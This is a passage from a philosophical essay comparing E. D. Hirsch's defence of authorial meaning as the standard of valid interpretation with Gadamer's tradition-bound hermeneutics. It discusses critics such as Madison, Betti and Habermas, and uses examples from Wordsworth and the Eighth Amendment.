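On the weak reading, the words have the same meaning whether a lawyer reads them in 1791 or today. Today's lawyer can ask about nitrogen, which no one in 1791 would have thought to do, and may notice implications that earlier readers missed. If the two lawyers disagree about whether the clause forbids whipping, they cannot both be right. The view is sensible, and Hirsch could accept most of it, but it makes Gadamer's claim much less surprising than it sounds.

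On the strong reading, both lawyers might be right. The clause could have allowed whipping in 1791 and forbid it now, although nobody has changed a word. Calling it the same text would then mean that it has the same wording and that one tradition has handed it down, much as people call an orchestra the same after all its original players have retired. The lawyers would no more contradict each other than someone in Glasgow who says it is raining contradicts someone in Cairo who says it isn't.

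This would be awkward for Gadamer, who wants old texts to be able to challenge their readers. If the situation of today's lawyer determined the whole meaning of the clause, she could find nothing in it to count against her. Gadamer says only that a reader's situation helps to determine the meaning, and Weberman likewise holds that a text has fixed properties that limit what anyone can correctly say about it. So even on the strong reading, some of a text's meaning must be independent of its present reader. Gadamer does not explain how much, or how the lawyer could tell which part.

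## Why does Hirsch make the author's meaning the test of a valid interpretation?

Hirsch (1967) argues in *Validity in Interpretation* that a text's meaning is what its author meant by it and does not depend on the present reader. Suppose a lawyer today finds that the punishments clause bears on execution by nitrogen in a way nobody considered in 1791. On Hirsch's view, she has noticed either something the drafters' meaning already covered or a new relation between that meaning and the present, and the meaning itself is unchanged.

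Hirsch was arguing mainly with other literary critics. In 1946 W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley published "The Intentional Fallacy", an essay against judging a poem's success by what the poet set out to do, and Wimsatt later extended the point to a poem's meaning. García Landa (1991) points out in *Authorial Intention in Literary Hermeneutics* that the essay mainly attacked critics who relied on plans and private thoughts that existed apart from the poem. Hirsch doesn't rely on these either. A comedian may plan to get a laugh and fail, but the audience can still understand the joke. Hirsch uses "the author's meaning" for something like the joke they understand, rather than the plan to make them laugh.

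### From ambiguous words to a shared standard

Suppose a professor writes in a reference, "I cannot recommend this candidate too highly." One member of the hiring committee reads this as lavish praise, and another as a warning that the professor can recommend the candidate only a little. English permits both readings. Hirsch thinks this is true of language generally, since the relation between words and meaning "must be indeterminate on the basis merely of rules and conventions". He thinks the sentence still has one definite meaning, because somebody used these words on a particular occasion.

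The two committee members cannot settle their disagreement by rereading the sentence. If each thinks the other is wrong, they must have in mind a standard that a reading could fail to meet. Hirsch says this standard has to be stable, because no reading could fail a standard that changed with each reading. It also has to be determinate, by which he means it is one thing and not another. A determinate meaning may still be vague. A man who says he will be home "around six" has no exact minute in mind, but his family would misunderstand him if they expected him at nine.

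Leschert (1992), in *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind*, explains Hirsch's reasoning. If each member's own understanding of the letter were the standard, there could be as many competing meanings as interpreters, all with an equal claim. Each of the five committee members would be right by their own standard and would have no reason to listen to the other four. But what the professor meant is the same no matter who is trying to find it out. Hirsch concludes that interpreters should try to understand what the author meant, and he calls this "the only compelling normative principle that has ever been brought forward".

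That claim covers only the alternatives people have proposed so far, so one good new alternative would refute it. Madison makes a more basic complaint in *A Critique of Hirsch's Validity*, which is that Hirsch assumes interpretation can be a science without asking whether it can, and then devises an object fixed enough for a science to study. Wanting a fixed standard does not create one, but the professor meant something by the letter before anyone on the committee wanted a standard, so in this case at least Hirsch did not have to invent the object.

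### What an author can mean without listing it

Hirsch says that interpreters look for verbal meaning, which he defines as what someone has willed to convey by a sequence of words, provided that the words can convey it to other people. When Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument", he may have willed that meaning, but the word could not convey it to her, so it does not fit Hirsch's definition.

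The cook who wrote "a moderate oven" is a harder case. A daughter who knew that her mother's stove ran hot might have understood what she meant, but a stranger would not. Hirsch (1960), in *Objective Interpretation*, says that verbal meaning is what people can understand under the norms of the language, "even if one must sometimes work hard to do so". The cook's verbal meaning differs from the public meaning of the phrase if that work may include finding out about her stove, but the two are much the same if readers may use only what cooks in general knew.

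Authors also mean things they do not have in mind at the time. Suppose a woman asks her neighbour to water the vegetables while she is away. She has forgotten about the courgettes behind the shed, but the neighbour would be wrong to let them die just because she wasn't thinking of them. She meant a kind of thing, the vegetables growing in her garden, which includes the courgettes but not the carrots in her fridge.

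Hirsch therefore describes verbal meaning more exactly as a "willed type". A type has a boundary between what belongs to it and what does not, and it can have any number of instances. The author wills the type without listing the instances. An implication belongs to the meaning if it belongs to that type, just as having a backbone belongs to being a mammal. The woman's notion of what needed watering sets the boundary here, not the dictionary entry for "vegetable", though her neighbour must be able to recognise it from her words and the circumstances. Hirsch thinks authors are usually unaware of some of what they mean.

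*On Validity in Interpretation*, on the blog A Mind for Madness, describes an example in which Hirsch applies this to law. A law requires all wheeled vehicles on a public road to stop at red lights. If hovering cars without wheels start using the roads, Hirsch thinks the law covers them. Presumably the legislators meant the sort of vehicle that people drive on roads, and mentioned wheels because all such vehicles had them. That is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to reconcile with the other half of his definition, because "wheeled" does not seem able to convey "with or without wheels". Hirsch returned to the problem of unforeseen cases in 1984 and 1994 and partly changed his mind.

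Hirsch rejects the Freudian interpretation of *Hamlet*, in which the prince secretly desires his mother, on the grounds that the character Shakespeare meant to create has no such desire. His objection is not that Freud lived later than Shakespeare. A playwright can create a character with a hidden desire centuries before anyone has a theory of it, so the date of an idea does not decide whether it belongs to a text's meaning.

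Hirsch also excludes from a text's meaning whatever it unintentionally reveals about its author. If a boy gives himself away when he lies, his listeners learn that he is lying, but that is not part of what he told them. The blogger doubts that readers can always make this distinction in writing. A story may have sexist undertones that its author never noticed, and these could be either part of the type he willed or a symptom of his attitudes. Hirsch can reply that the answer depends on the kind of story the author meant to tell. But the author may have had no definite idea about that, in which case there may be no answer.

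### The same meaning in new surroundings

*Validity in Interpretation* defines a text's meaning as what the author meant by the words, and its significance as a relation between that meaning and a person, a situation or "indeed anything imaginable". A poet of sixty may be ashamed of a patriotic poem he wrote at twenty. The poem has a new significance for him, but it still means what it did when he wrote it. If its meaning had changed with his opinions, he would have no reason to be ashamed.

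Hirsch's distinction between meaning and significance can be applied to law. In a 1985 speech, U.S. Supreme Court Justice William Brennan asked what the words of the Constitution mean "in our time". An article in Public Discourse argues that, on Hirsch's view, Brennan confused meaning with significance. A judge who follows Hirsch would first ask what the words meant and then how that meaning relates to the case. This argument does not show that Brennan was wrong, since he could reject the distinction.

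In *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), Hirsch recalls first finding the distinction between meaning and significance in Husserl's *Experience and Judgment*, which describes the "inner and outer horizons" of anything a person knows. For example, someone who sees a box from the front takes it to have a back. The unseen sides belong to its inner horizon, and the table it stands on belongs to its outer horizon. A text's unstated implications are like the unseen sides of the box, and its significance is like the box's relation to the table. Gadamer used the same idea to argue that a text's meaning cannot be separated from its reader's situation.

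Madison thinks that Hirsch had read only Husserl's early work and missed Husserl's later view that objects have no meaning or being apart from consciousness. Madison is wrong about his reading, because Hirsch's 1960 essay cites *Experience and Judgment*, one of Husserl's last works. Hirsch also accepts that people know objects only as their minds present them. But he denies that a change in one part of a person's outlook must change everything she knows. A woman who loses her religious faith may see her whole life differently and still understand a bus timetable as she did before.

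Hirsch defends the distinction mainly by appealing to recognition. People can recognise an inkwell they saw yesterday even though the light, their mood and the papers around it have changed. If they could not separate a thing from its surroundings, they could never know it was the same one. Hirsch concludes that the distinction is natural and universal, and that nobody who calls it artificial could live by that opinion.

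This is a good reply to the claim that a new context always produces a new object. It is weaker as an argument about texts, because everyone agrees where an inkwell stops and the desk begins, but not on what belongs to a text. Weberman, for example, thinks that a text's later relations are part of what readers are trying to understand. People also sometimes feel sure they have recognised something when they are wrong, as when they mistake one twin for the other.

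A joke is closer to a text than an inkwell is. People can recognise a joke they have heard before, even if it was funny at a wedding and would cause serious offence at the office. They also recognise it when someone retells it in different words or in another language, so they cannot be recognising only the wording. They seem to recognise something like its meaning, which has stayed the same while its effect on people has changed. Hirsch argues along these lines in a later chapter, where he defends the idea that the same thing can be said in different words. His argument makes it harder to defend the strong reading of Gadamer, on which an old text may keep only its wording and its place in a tradition.

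The line between meaning and significance also depends on what someone chooses to study. Hirsch borrows an example from the French critic Lucien Goldmann. A scholar who relates Pascal's *Pensées* to Jansenism, the strict Catholic movement to which Pascal belonged, is dealing with the significance of the *Pensées*. If her subject is Jansenism, she is dealing with its meaning. Inside and outside are relative in the same way, since a kitchen is outside the pantry and inside the house. So this dependence doesn't make the distinction artificial, as critics might claim.

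### How an interpretation becomes probable

Even if a text has one fixed meaning, an interpreter can't directly observe what the author meant. Hirsch therefore separates guessing what a text means from testing the guess. He doesn't think there could be a method for making good guesses. But once people have several guesses, they can use evidence to compare them in what he calls "a ruthlessly critical process of validation".

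Hirsch sometimes defines validity as a match between an interpretation and the text's meaning, but validation can only show that one interpretation is more probable than its rivals on the evidence so far. An interpretation that is valid in this sense may be incorrect, and a newly discovered letter could make it invalid even though the text's meaning hasn't changed. Madison objects that if nobody can ever compare an interpretation with the author's meaning, it makes no sense to say that one comes closer than another. But one diagnosis can be far more likely than another even if a doctor in a remote village can never confirm either.

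Hirsch's 1960 essay gives four criteria for judging an interpretation. The interpretation must be possible in the language of the author's time. In a poem of 1744, God raises "his plastic arm", and an interpreter may not take this to mean an arm made of synthetic material, because "plastic" then meant able to shape things. An interpretation must also account for all the words in the text and suit the text's genre. Hirsch warns that readers easily mistake the genre. Some of his students began a poem by John Donne believing it was about death, and then found support for this throughout.

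The remaining criterion is that the interpretation must make the text coherent. Hirsch regards this as necessary but not enough, because an interpretation can be coherent and wrong, as his students' was. When rival interpretations are equally coherent, he thinks an interpreter has to look beyond the text for its most probable context, which means reconstructing the author's outlook as far as it is relevant to the text.

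Hirsch's example is William Wordsworth's poem "A slumber did my spirit seal". In the first stanza, the speaker remembers having had no fears for a girl who seemed beyond the reach of time. In the second she is dead. She cannot move, hear or see, and is "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees". The American critic Cleanth Brooks found these lines horrible because the girl has become one more lifeless object. The English critic F. W. Bateson thought she was "more alive now that she is dead", as part of the life of nature.

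René Wellek, another critic, had suggested that the most inclusive interpretation of a text is the most correct. Hirsch answers that no interpretation could include both of these readings, since they give the ending opposite emphases. His four criteria don't settle the choice either, because the words allow both readings and each is coherent. A reader who takes rocks and stones to be dead things can conclude that the girl is now as dead as they are, while a reader who takes them to be alive can conclude that she has joined them.

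Hirsch therefore asks how Wordsworth saw rocks and stones. He thinks that Wordsworth probably regarded them as "deeply alive" in 1799, and that bitter irony was foreign to his outlook at the time. He concludes that Bateson's interpretation is more probable, though overstated.

Other scholars have found this too quick. Pettersson, in *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics*, complains that Hirsch provides very little biographical evidence and gets the date slightly wrong, since Wordsworth most likely wrote the poem in Germany in the last months of 1798. Pettersson also says that Bateson relied on the text alone, but Bateson cited lines from Wordsworth's long poem *The Prelude* to show that stones and trees had a mystical value for Wordsworth. Pettersson offers better evidence from "Tintern Abbey", a hopeful poem Wordsworth wrote in July 1798, less than six months before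 the disputed one. It describes a spirit that "rolls through all things", and the disputed poem uses the same verb. Pettersson ends up with a qualified version of Bateson's view.

Hall, in *Wordsworth's "Lucy" Poems*, also looks for the right context but finds a different one. He doubts that Wordsworth was ever much of a pantheist (someone who believes God is present in all of nature). He thinks the poet's state of mind during a bleak winter in the German town of Goslar matters more than his usual attitudes. While there, Wordsworth wrote several poems about death, including others about the girl he calls Lucy, in which remembering her only reminds the speaker of his loss. Hall reads "A slumber" as expressing a humanism close to tragedy, rather than despair or pantheism.

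Hirsch's principles give Hall some support. In *Validity in Interpretation* he holds that evidence about a narrow class of cases usually counts for more than evidence about a wide one. Wordsworth's beliefs are therefore a better guide to the poem than those of most people in 1798, and by the same reasoning what he wrote at Goslar is a better guide than his general philosophy. But the Goslar poems are few and vary a good deal in tone, and none of the evidence from that winter explains away the echo of "Tintern Abbey". A careful reader could still side with Pettersson or with Hall. Hall notes that Hirsch's theory does not depend on whether Wordsworth was a pantheist. Under the theory, critics should argue about letters and neighbouring poems instead of about which reading they prefer, as Pettersson and Hall both did.

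### A norm that readers choose

Some readings were hard to classify in Hirsch's original terms. A committee member who misreads the professor's letter has not grasped its meaning, so she cannot relate that meaning to anything. Yet her misreading may matter a great deal to the candidate. In 1976 Hirsch therefore widened "meaning" to "that which a text is taken to represent" by any reader. Under this definition, the misreading is also a meaning and has its own significance.

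Walter Kaiser, a biblical scholar who had welcomed the original distinction, thought that Hirsch had abandoned the author. Leschert argues that Hirsch had not, because he still told interpreters to look for the author's meaning. Leschert is right, but the change made Hirsch's position easier to question. Under the 1967 definition, the meaning of a text simply was what its author meant. The wider definition allows other meanings, so Hirsch needs a separate reason for preferring the author's.

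Hirsch says the authorial norm is the only practical one for a discipline that aims at knowledge, but he does not claim that the nature of texts requires it or that anyone has to pursue such a discipline. The same words can represent many things, and readers decide which of them to look for. He had already written in 1967 that "no necessity requires the object of interpretation to be determinate or indeterminate", though so briefly that most people overlooked it. This partly answers Madison, since Hirsch openly makes the norm conditional on wanting knowledge from interpretation. He thinks readers can in principle recover what an author meant, but whether they should try is an ethical question.

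Hirsch's ethical argument, as Leschert summarises it, resembles Kant's principle that people should never treat one another merely as means. Speech is an extension of the speaker, so using someone's words for one's own purposes, with no regard for what that person meant, is something like using the person. People are indignant when others distort what they have said, so they ought not to distort what others say. Hirsch concludes that professional interpreters should not disregard an author's intention unless there is "a powerful overriding value" in doing so.

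Hirsch allows that readers sometimes have good reason to depart from the author's meaning. Medieval Christians turned pagan Greek and Roman literature into allegories to fit their own thinking, and an adult reading to small children may sensibly change what a story means. But Hirsch thinks people who do this all the time lose a good deal, because they keep finding their own ideas in books and never meet anyone else's. Gordon (1980) thinks most readers follow the authorial norm anyway, whether or not they are fully aware of it.

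The ethical argument is convincing about misrepresentation. A critic wrongs Wordsworth if she says that he meant to express horror when she knows he did not. But if she says that the last two lines can express horror, whatever he meant by them, she attributes nothing to him. In the same way, a jazz musician who plays a hymn as a dance tune is not telling the audience that the composer wanted them to dance. García Landa also regards criticism that ignores the author as perfectly legitimate, provided that the critic is clear about what she is doing. The argument seems to require critics to be honest about whose meaning they are reporting, but it does not seem to require all of them to report the author's.

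### Whether another fixed standard would do

Hirsch's argument about correctness requires a standard that is stable, determinate and the same for everyone. The author's meaning could be one, but so could public meaning, which also does not vary with the opinions of later readers. Leschert says that an interpreter must look for either the author's meaning or someone else's. Hirsch usually supposes that the alternative is the interpreter's own meaning, but it could be the first readers'. Either standard would rule out reading a synthetic arm into the poem of 1744.

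Hirsch replies that it is futile to ask what the language of a text says, because the question "can have no determinate answer". This is a fair criticism of Wimsatt and Beardsley, who wanted critics to rely on public language but allowed in a note that words might contribute new meanings to a poem after it was written, so their standard could change over time. A public standard tied to a date would avoid this problem. It need not be limited to the dictionary, since the first readers also knew something about the occasion and how people normally spoke. Academics know that "I cannot recommend this candidate too highly" is a stock phrase of praise. If the professor privately meant it as a warning, a committee that appointed the candidate could reasonably say that it had read the letter correctly.

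Public meaning is sometimes ambiguous where authorial meaning is not. Beardsley's example was "Vote for Senator Kennedy!", said when Robert and Edward Kennedy were both senators. He said that a speaker could not make the words mean Edward just by thinking of him. García Landa replies that the words become less ambiguous once we find out whom the speaker had in mind. Perhaps they are answering different questions. A friend who learns that it was Edward now knows what the speaker meant, but the crowd still can't tell from the words which Kennedy it was. If Wordsworth's first readers would have disagreed as Brooks and Bateson did, his ending had no single public meaning on that point, and only what he meant could show that one of them was right.

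The reverse can happen with a law if the legislators meant different things by words that most people would understand in one way. Neither standard is certain to settle every question, and Hirsch cannot require that one do so, since he accepts that a determinate meaning may be vague.

Hirsch says that followers of Heidegger sometimes told him he had misunderstood Heidegger. He is happy to concede the point, because anyone who makes this accusation assumes that Heidegger's text has a definite meaning which a reader can get right. His accusers do assume some standard, but it need not be what Heidegger had in mind. They might have meant that Hirsch had misread the German, or had ignored what any informed reader of the time would have noticed.

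Hirsch's case for the author over the public therefore rests mostly on the ethical argument, which is stronger for some texts than for others. Someone who reads a friend's letter owes it to the friend to find out what he meant. But legislators write a statute to give orders to other people, who deserve respect too. A thief who faced 39 stripes under the statute of 1790 could not have asked the members of Congress what they meant, so he could only have gone by what their words would convey to someone in his position.

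## Can a tradition-bound account tell a correct reading from a wrong one?

In 1965, two years before *Validity in Interpretation*, Hirsch published a long review of *Truth and Method*. He imagined two people who disagree about a text at the same moment and asked, "What principle would they have for determining who is more nearly right?" Gadamer says a great deal about why readers in different centuries differ, but these two live in the same century, and much the same history has influenced them both. Madison usually sides with Gadamer against Hirsch, but in *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity*, which includes his critique of Hirsch, he quotes this question and calls the problem the most urgent in the actual work of interpretation.

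Gadamer said little about Hirsch directly. His afterword to *Truth and Method* mentions Hirsch's book once, as the work of one of Betti's foremost successors. Gadamer's defence has to come mostly from the main text and from his replies to Betti, who had made similar complaints a few years earlier.

### Tradition as a standard

Hirsch supposed that Gadamer, having ruled out the author's meaning as the standard, must judge a reading by whether it continues the tradition. But the tradition of a text is the history of how people have interpreted it. Every new interpretation joins that history and changes it, so nobody can use it as a fixed standard.

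The tradition also contains conflicting readings. In 1963 the Supreme Court of Delaware held that the state could constitutionally whip convicts. Five years later, a federal appeals court held that prison officials in Arkansas violated the Eighth Amendment by whipping prisoners with a strap. A lawyer who looks to the tradition to find out which court was right will find both rulings there. According to Bilen (2000), in *The Historicity of Understanding and the Problem of Relativism*, Hirsch called the result "hermeneutic nihilism" because it leaves a text with no determinate meaning.

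Gadamer can answer that he never treated tradition as the test of a correct reading. He says people get their questions and assumptions from tradition, and some of those assumptions are false. Lauren Swayne Barthold defends him this way in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing tradition as more of a provocation than a conserving force. On her account, people can live within a tradition only by altering it to suit their circumstances.

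So Hirsch was attacking a view that Gadamer did not hold. But if tradition isn't the standard, the two people who disagree still need to know what is.

### Whether the details fit

Gadamer does offer a criterion of correct understanding, the "harmony of all the details with the whole", and writes that a reader who fails to achieve it has failed to understand. He thinks misreadings tend to become apparent, because a person who has misheard a speaker will sooner or later be unable to fit what they heard with everything else.

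Readers can often correct a misreading by checking it against the rest of the text. When Juliet asks "wherefore art thou Romeo?", she is asking why he has to be Romeo, a member of the family hers is feuding with. Many people think she wants to know where he is, which suits the scene, since it is dark and Romeo is hiding in the garden below. But she goes on to tell him to deny his father and refuse his name, which would be an odd thing to say to someone she was trying to find. A careful reader could work out from those lines that "wherefore" means "why", without using a dictionary.

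Hirsch's students had a coherent reading of Donne that was wrong, and readers could not use coherence to choose between Brooks's and Bateson's readings of Wordsworth. Gadamer doesn't say what readers should do when two readings fit the text equally well.

Gadamer also leaves it unclear what belongs to the whole that the details must fit. An interpretation of the punishments clause that forbids whipping fits badly if the whole includes the statute of 1790, in which the Congress that proposed the clause prescribed whipping, while an interpretation that allows whipping fits badly if the whole includes court decisions since 1968. Gadamer thinks later reception helps to determine what a text means, so he has some reason to include the recent cases. Hirsch would leave them out because he would count them as part of the clause's significance, not its meaning. The two could therefore agree that details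 must fit the whole and still reach opposite conclusions about whipping.

### Grasping the original before fusing it

Hirsch's second objection concerns the fusion of horizons. He asked how an interpreter could fuse the text's perspective with her own unless she had already grasped the text's. To grasp it, she would have to get outside her own perspective, which he took Gadamer to say was impossible.

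Gadamer replies in the afterword that working out a text's historical horizon is "always already a fusion of horizons", so a reader never starts with the original by itself. To think in the concepts of the past, people have to relate them to their own. For example, a student who meets the Latin word *familia* will probably start from "family", then correct her idea when she learns that a Roman *familia* could include slaves. She never has the Roman concept in mind without something modern to compare it to.

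That answers Hirsch's objection if he meant that one step must come before the other in time. But if the student decides that a *familia* never included slaves, she is wrong about Rome, however thoroughly she has related the word to her own ideas. She can be wrong only if there is a fact about what Romans used the word for, and that fact can't depend on her situation.

Gadamer relies on such facts himself. In a 1965 essay, now a supplement to *Truth and Method*, he discusses Collingwood's claim that historians can rethink the thoughts of people in the past. Collingwood's example was Plato's *Theaetetus*, which examines the idea that knowledge is perception. He thought a modern reader could rethink Plato's argument even without knowing what had prompted it. Gadamer objects, as Hirsch could have, that the reader will succeed only by grasping "the true Platonic context", and asks who could do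 this without setting aside modern ideas about perception.

### One text or many

The third objection is that if people always understand a text differently, nothing shows that they are understanding that text. In the party game where players whisper a message along a line, an unbroken chain connects the last player to the first, and each player may understand the previous one fairly well, but the last may still announce something the first never said.

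Readers have an advantage over these players because they can go back to the original words. On the weak reading of Gadamer, this should keep them in touch with a meaning that is already there. It helps less on the strong reading, where the reader's situation partly determines the meaning. Each generation could then return to the same words and still find that they meant something new.

Gadamer accepts part of the objection. He calls the idea of a single interpretation that is correct "in itself" a foolish ideal, because he thinks there cannot be one. But he denies that this makes correctness a matter of individual opinion. He says that an interpreter is still bound by the text, and that an interpretation is right when it can disappear behind what it interprets. Good subtitles do this when people watching a foreign film stop noticing them and feel that they are listening to the characters.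 However, viewers who do not speak the language can stop noticing bad subtitles just as easily.

Critics often call Gadamer a relativist. A relativist here thinks a reading can be correct for one reader and incorrect for another, with no further question about which of them is right. Bilen defends him by arguing that the limits Gadamer describes belong to human understanding and not to the things people are trying to understand, which is true on the weak reading.

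On the strong reading, the answer depends on what counts as a reader's situation. If each person has their own, two lawyers who disagree in the same courtroom may both be right, and Gadamer is a relativist. If everyone in a period shares one situation, at least one of the lawyers may be wrong, but Hirsch's question of how to tell remains. Gadamer usually writes as if a period shares one situation, so he can probably avoid relativism.

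Hirsch made two further criticisms in *The Aims of Interpretation* that seem to misread Gadamer. He argued that the distance between historical periods is tiny compared with the gap between any two people, so someone who thinks the past is inscrutable should think the same of their neighbours. But as Bilen points out, Gadamer doesn't think the past is inscrutable. He starts from readers' familiarity with what they have inherited. Hirsch also claimed that a reader's prior understanding, as Heidegger and Gadamer describe it, can never change, and proposed replacing the concept with "corrigible schemata", patterns of expectation that people revise as they read. But Gadamer had already said that readers constantly replace their first expectations with more suitable ones.

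### Betti's canons

Betti thought interpreters needed rules, which he called canons. Bilen lists four. To illustrate them, suppose a retired sailor is reading a ship's log from 1805 and finds the entry "the glass fell all night".

- The first canon is the autonomy of the object. The sailor should judge the entry by what the captain meant to record, and not by what would interest a sailor today.
- The second is coherence. He should read the entry together with the rest of the log, which might mention a storm the next morning.
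- The third is the actuality of understanding. He can reconstruct what the captain meant only through his own experience, which tells him that "the glass" is a barometer.
- The fourth is adequacy of meaning. He should bring his own outlook into harmony with the log and keep his prejudices under control, for instance by not blaming the captain for ignoring a radio forecast.

Gadamer does not dispute the second or third canon, and he also tells readers to watch their prejudices. He and Betti disagree mainly about the first. Betti complained that Gadamer lets a reader reach an agreement with a text without any guarantee that they have understood it correctly. If a reader brings assumptions to the log and finds that it makes good sense, that may only be because they read those assumptions into it. Betti concluded that Gadamer had given up objectivity.

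Gadamer again answered that he was describing understanding, not proposing a method. In the afterword he adds that he had pointed out the limits of historians' objectivity without recommending them. Nobody expects mathematical logic to make people think more logically, he says, so nobody should fear that a philosophy of understanding will make scholars careless. He also admits that he exaggerated the tension between truth and method for polemical reasons, and compares this to straightening something crooked by bending it the other way.

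This clears Gadamer of encouraging scholars to be careless, though he does more than describe. A doctor can describe how eyes work without taking a view on who has read the bottom line of the chart correctly. But Gadamer takes a view on correctness, because he offers a criterion for it and denies that any interpretation could be correct in itself. Betti was entitled to ask him to defend those claims.

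Gadamer also criticized Betti, who described interpretation as retracing the author's creative process in reverse and thought that only a mind on the author's level could do this. Gadamer found it strange to seek objectivity through such a psychological feat. If a reader has to be Plato's equal to understand Plato, few readers could know that they had succeeded. The criticism is a good one, but it applies to Betti's account of how people reach the author's meaning and does not show that there is no such meaning.

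Bilen thinks Betti fails his own test, because Betti requires an interpretation to match what the author intended but also says that interpretation is never complete. These two claims are compatible, because a person can keep improving a map of a coast that stays where it is. Another remark Bilen quotes is a bigger problem for Betti. It says that the meaning of old texts is "constantly reborn through life" and forever transformed. If Betti meant this literally, the captain's entry would lack the autonomy he claimed for it.

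The canons do not provide the guarantee that Betti found missing in Gadamer. Pettersson and Hall both tried to recover what Wordsworth meant, and they disagreed. The first canon gives readers a useful aim, but they can follow it conscientiously and still misread the text.

### Whether Hirsch has a better standard

In *A Critique of Hirsch's Validity*, Madison argues that Hirsch assumes the objectivity he needs. Madison also objects to Hirsch's description of the author's meaning as identical with itself and unchanging. He says that philosophers traditionally gave these properties to substances, and that Hirsch has turned meaning into a thing.

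But something can stay the same without being an object. If a man promised in March to repay a loan by June, what he promised is the same whenever anyone asks about it, and we don't have to suppose that the promise is an object stored somewhere. Hirsch needs the author's meaning to be fixed only in this sense, though some of his language suggests a stronger claim.

Madison's alternative comes from Husserl. Someone looking at a house sees only one side at a time, and on Husserl's later view the real house is what an unlimited series of such experiences would agree on. Madison thinks that a text's meaning is likewise the goal of interpretation and does not exist apart from interpretation. He argues that scholars in fact prefer one interpretation to another because it seems more fruitful and promises to make better sense of the text. He compares these scholars to scientists who adopt a new theory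 before it has proved itself, as the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn described. For Madison, calling an interpretation true means only that the community of interpreters generally accepts it.

Linear B is a problem for this view. At the start of 1952, most scholars of the tablets believed that they were not in Greek. On Madison's test, those scholars were right until Ventris persuaded them otherwise, so Ventris was wrong when he first worked out the answer. Madison could reply by using the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, whom he also quotes, and who held that reality does not depend on what any finite number of people think about it. The true interpretation might then be the one that interpreters would accept if they could investigate forever. That is more plausible, but two people who disagree today cannot consult an endless inquiry any more than they can look inside the author's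 head. There would also have to be some reason why interpreters would accept one reading rather than another, and for Linear B the obvious reason is that the scribes wrote in Greek.

Madison concedes in *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* that interpreters need methods and recognised criteria. He says it is not enough to reply, as Gadamer sometimes seems to, that the subject matter is the criterion.

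In *The Critical Circle* (1978), the American philosopher David Hoy attacked other parts of Hirsch's theory. Hirsch had compared his distinction between meaning and significance to one drawn by the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses although both refer to the planet Venus. Hoy objects that Hirsch misread Frege. The two phrases refer to an object, whereas significance is a relation between a text's meaning and a reader's concerns. Hirsch's distinction does not need the comparison, though, because the poet who is ashamed of his early patriotic verses still illustrates it.

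Hoy's complaint about Hirsch's idea of an author is more serious. Sometimes Hirsch's author is a historical person with a will, and sometimes it is closer to the speaker of the poem. The speaker of Robert Browning's "My Last Duchess" is a duke who boasts about how he dealt with his wife, and Browning plainly did not share his attitude. Scholars can use letters and neighbouring poems as evidence if the author is the historical person, as Hall did with those Wordsworth wrote at Goslar, but such evidence matters much less if the author is only a speaker whom readers find in the text. Hirsch needs the author to be the historical person, because two readers who disagree about a poem may also find different speakers in it.

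### Whether readers make progress

Gadamer might say that readers improve over time even without a fixed standard. He says that distance in time filters out errors, and that conversation with others exposes prejudices a reader would not have noticed alone. Larrauri Pertierra (2022) argues in *Gadamer's Historically Effected and Effective Consciousness* that this leaves progress uncertain.

Larrauri Pertierra distinguishes between wanting to understand someone accurately and wanting what we learn to mean something to us. Gadamer explains the second aim well. He thinks readers who tried to reproduce a past outlook exactly, leaving out their own, would learn nothing that mattered to them. Accuracy is harder for him to explain, because readers always judge it from within their own outlook.

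For Gadamer, people reach an understanding by asking and answering questions about a shared subject, and this process has no end. Larrauri Pertierra points out that people could continue it forever without their interpretations of the same thing ever cohering. Suppose two scholars spend forty years on the punishments clause. Each reads everything the other writes and becomes more sophisticated, but one still takes "unusual" to mean rare and the other still takes it to mean contrary to long custom. Gadamer gives no reason to expect that they will converge, or that either is getting closer to the truth. Larrauri Pertierra concludes only that Gadamer has not ruled out relativism, not that he is a relativist.

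Hirsch can't promise that the scholars will agree either, since the evidence about the drafters may run out. But he can say that a scholar makes progress by getting closer to what the drafters meant, even if nobody can tell that this has happened. Gadamer prefers to say that people understand differently and not better, which makes it hard to see what filtering out errors is supposed to achieve.

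### Traditions that rest on force

The philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas raised another problem in 1967. He admired Gadamer's criticism of the idea that social scientists can observe society from no particular standpoint, but he thought Gadamer trusted tradition too much. As Bilen explains, Habermas held that work and power shape a society along with language, and that they can distort the language in which its members understand themselves. People may then agree only because they have been forced or deceived, without being able to see it.

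An edition of the Bible published in London in 1807 shows how this could happen. It was for missionaries to use with enslaved people in the British West Indies. The editors left out most of the Old Testament, including the Israelites' escape from slavery in Egypt, but kept Paul's instruction that servants should obey their masters. Someone who knew only this book could have read it carefully and made all the details fit the whole, but she could not have told from the text that the editors had removed anything.

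Habermas took psychoanalysis as his model for dealing with such cases. A therapist doesn't take everything a patient says at face value, and uses a theory to explain how the patient came to misunderstand themselves. Habermas wanted a "depth hermeneutics" that would do something similar for whole societies. His standard was the agreement people would reach in a discussion free from compulsion.

Gadamer doubted that reason had so much power. Students were then writing the names of Marx, Mao and Marcuse on walls, and he remarked in the afterword that none of them owed his popularity to unconstrained dialogue. He also questioned the comparison with therapy. A therapist's task is to bring a patient who has asked for help back into a community whose norms others already share, but citizens have not asked social theorists to treat them. Gadamer had earlier compared someone who always sees through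 others to a spoilsport nobody wants in the game.

His main reply is that critics also start from within a tradition. When people free themselves from old ties, they form new ones, and nobody can ever examine everything at once. Becoming aware of an authority also doesn't always lead people to reject it. They may decide they agree with what it taught them and freely carry it on.

The example of the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass supports Gadamer here. Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote in 1845 that there was the widest possible difference between the Christianity of the country and "the Christianity of Christ". He could condemn the slaveholders without stepping outside every tradition, because he judged them by the standards of a religion they claimed to share.

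But Douglass could read the whole Bible, and he had learned to read against his master's orders. Someone with only the 1807 edition would have lacked much of what Douglass used. Gadamer shows that critics need some tradition to start from, but he doesn't show that every tradition contains what its members need to criticise it. Habermas is right that a tradition can lack this, and that those who control it can make sure it does.

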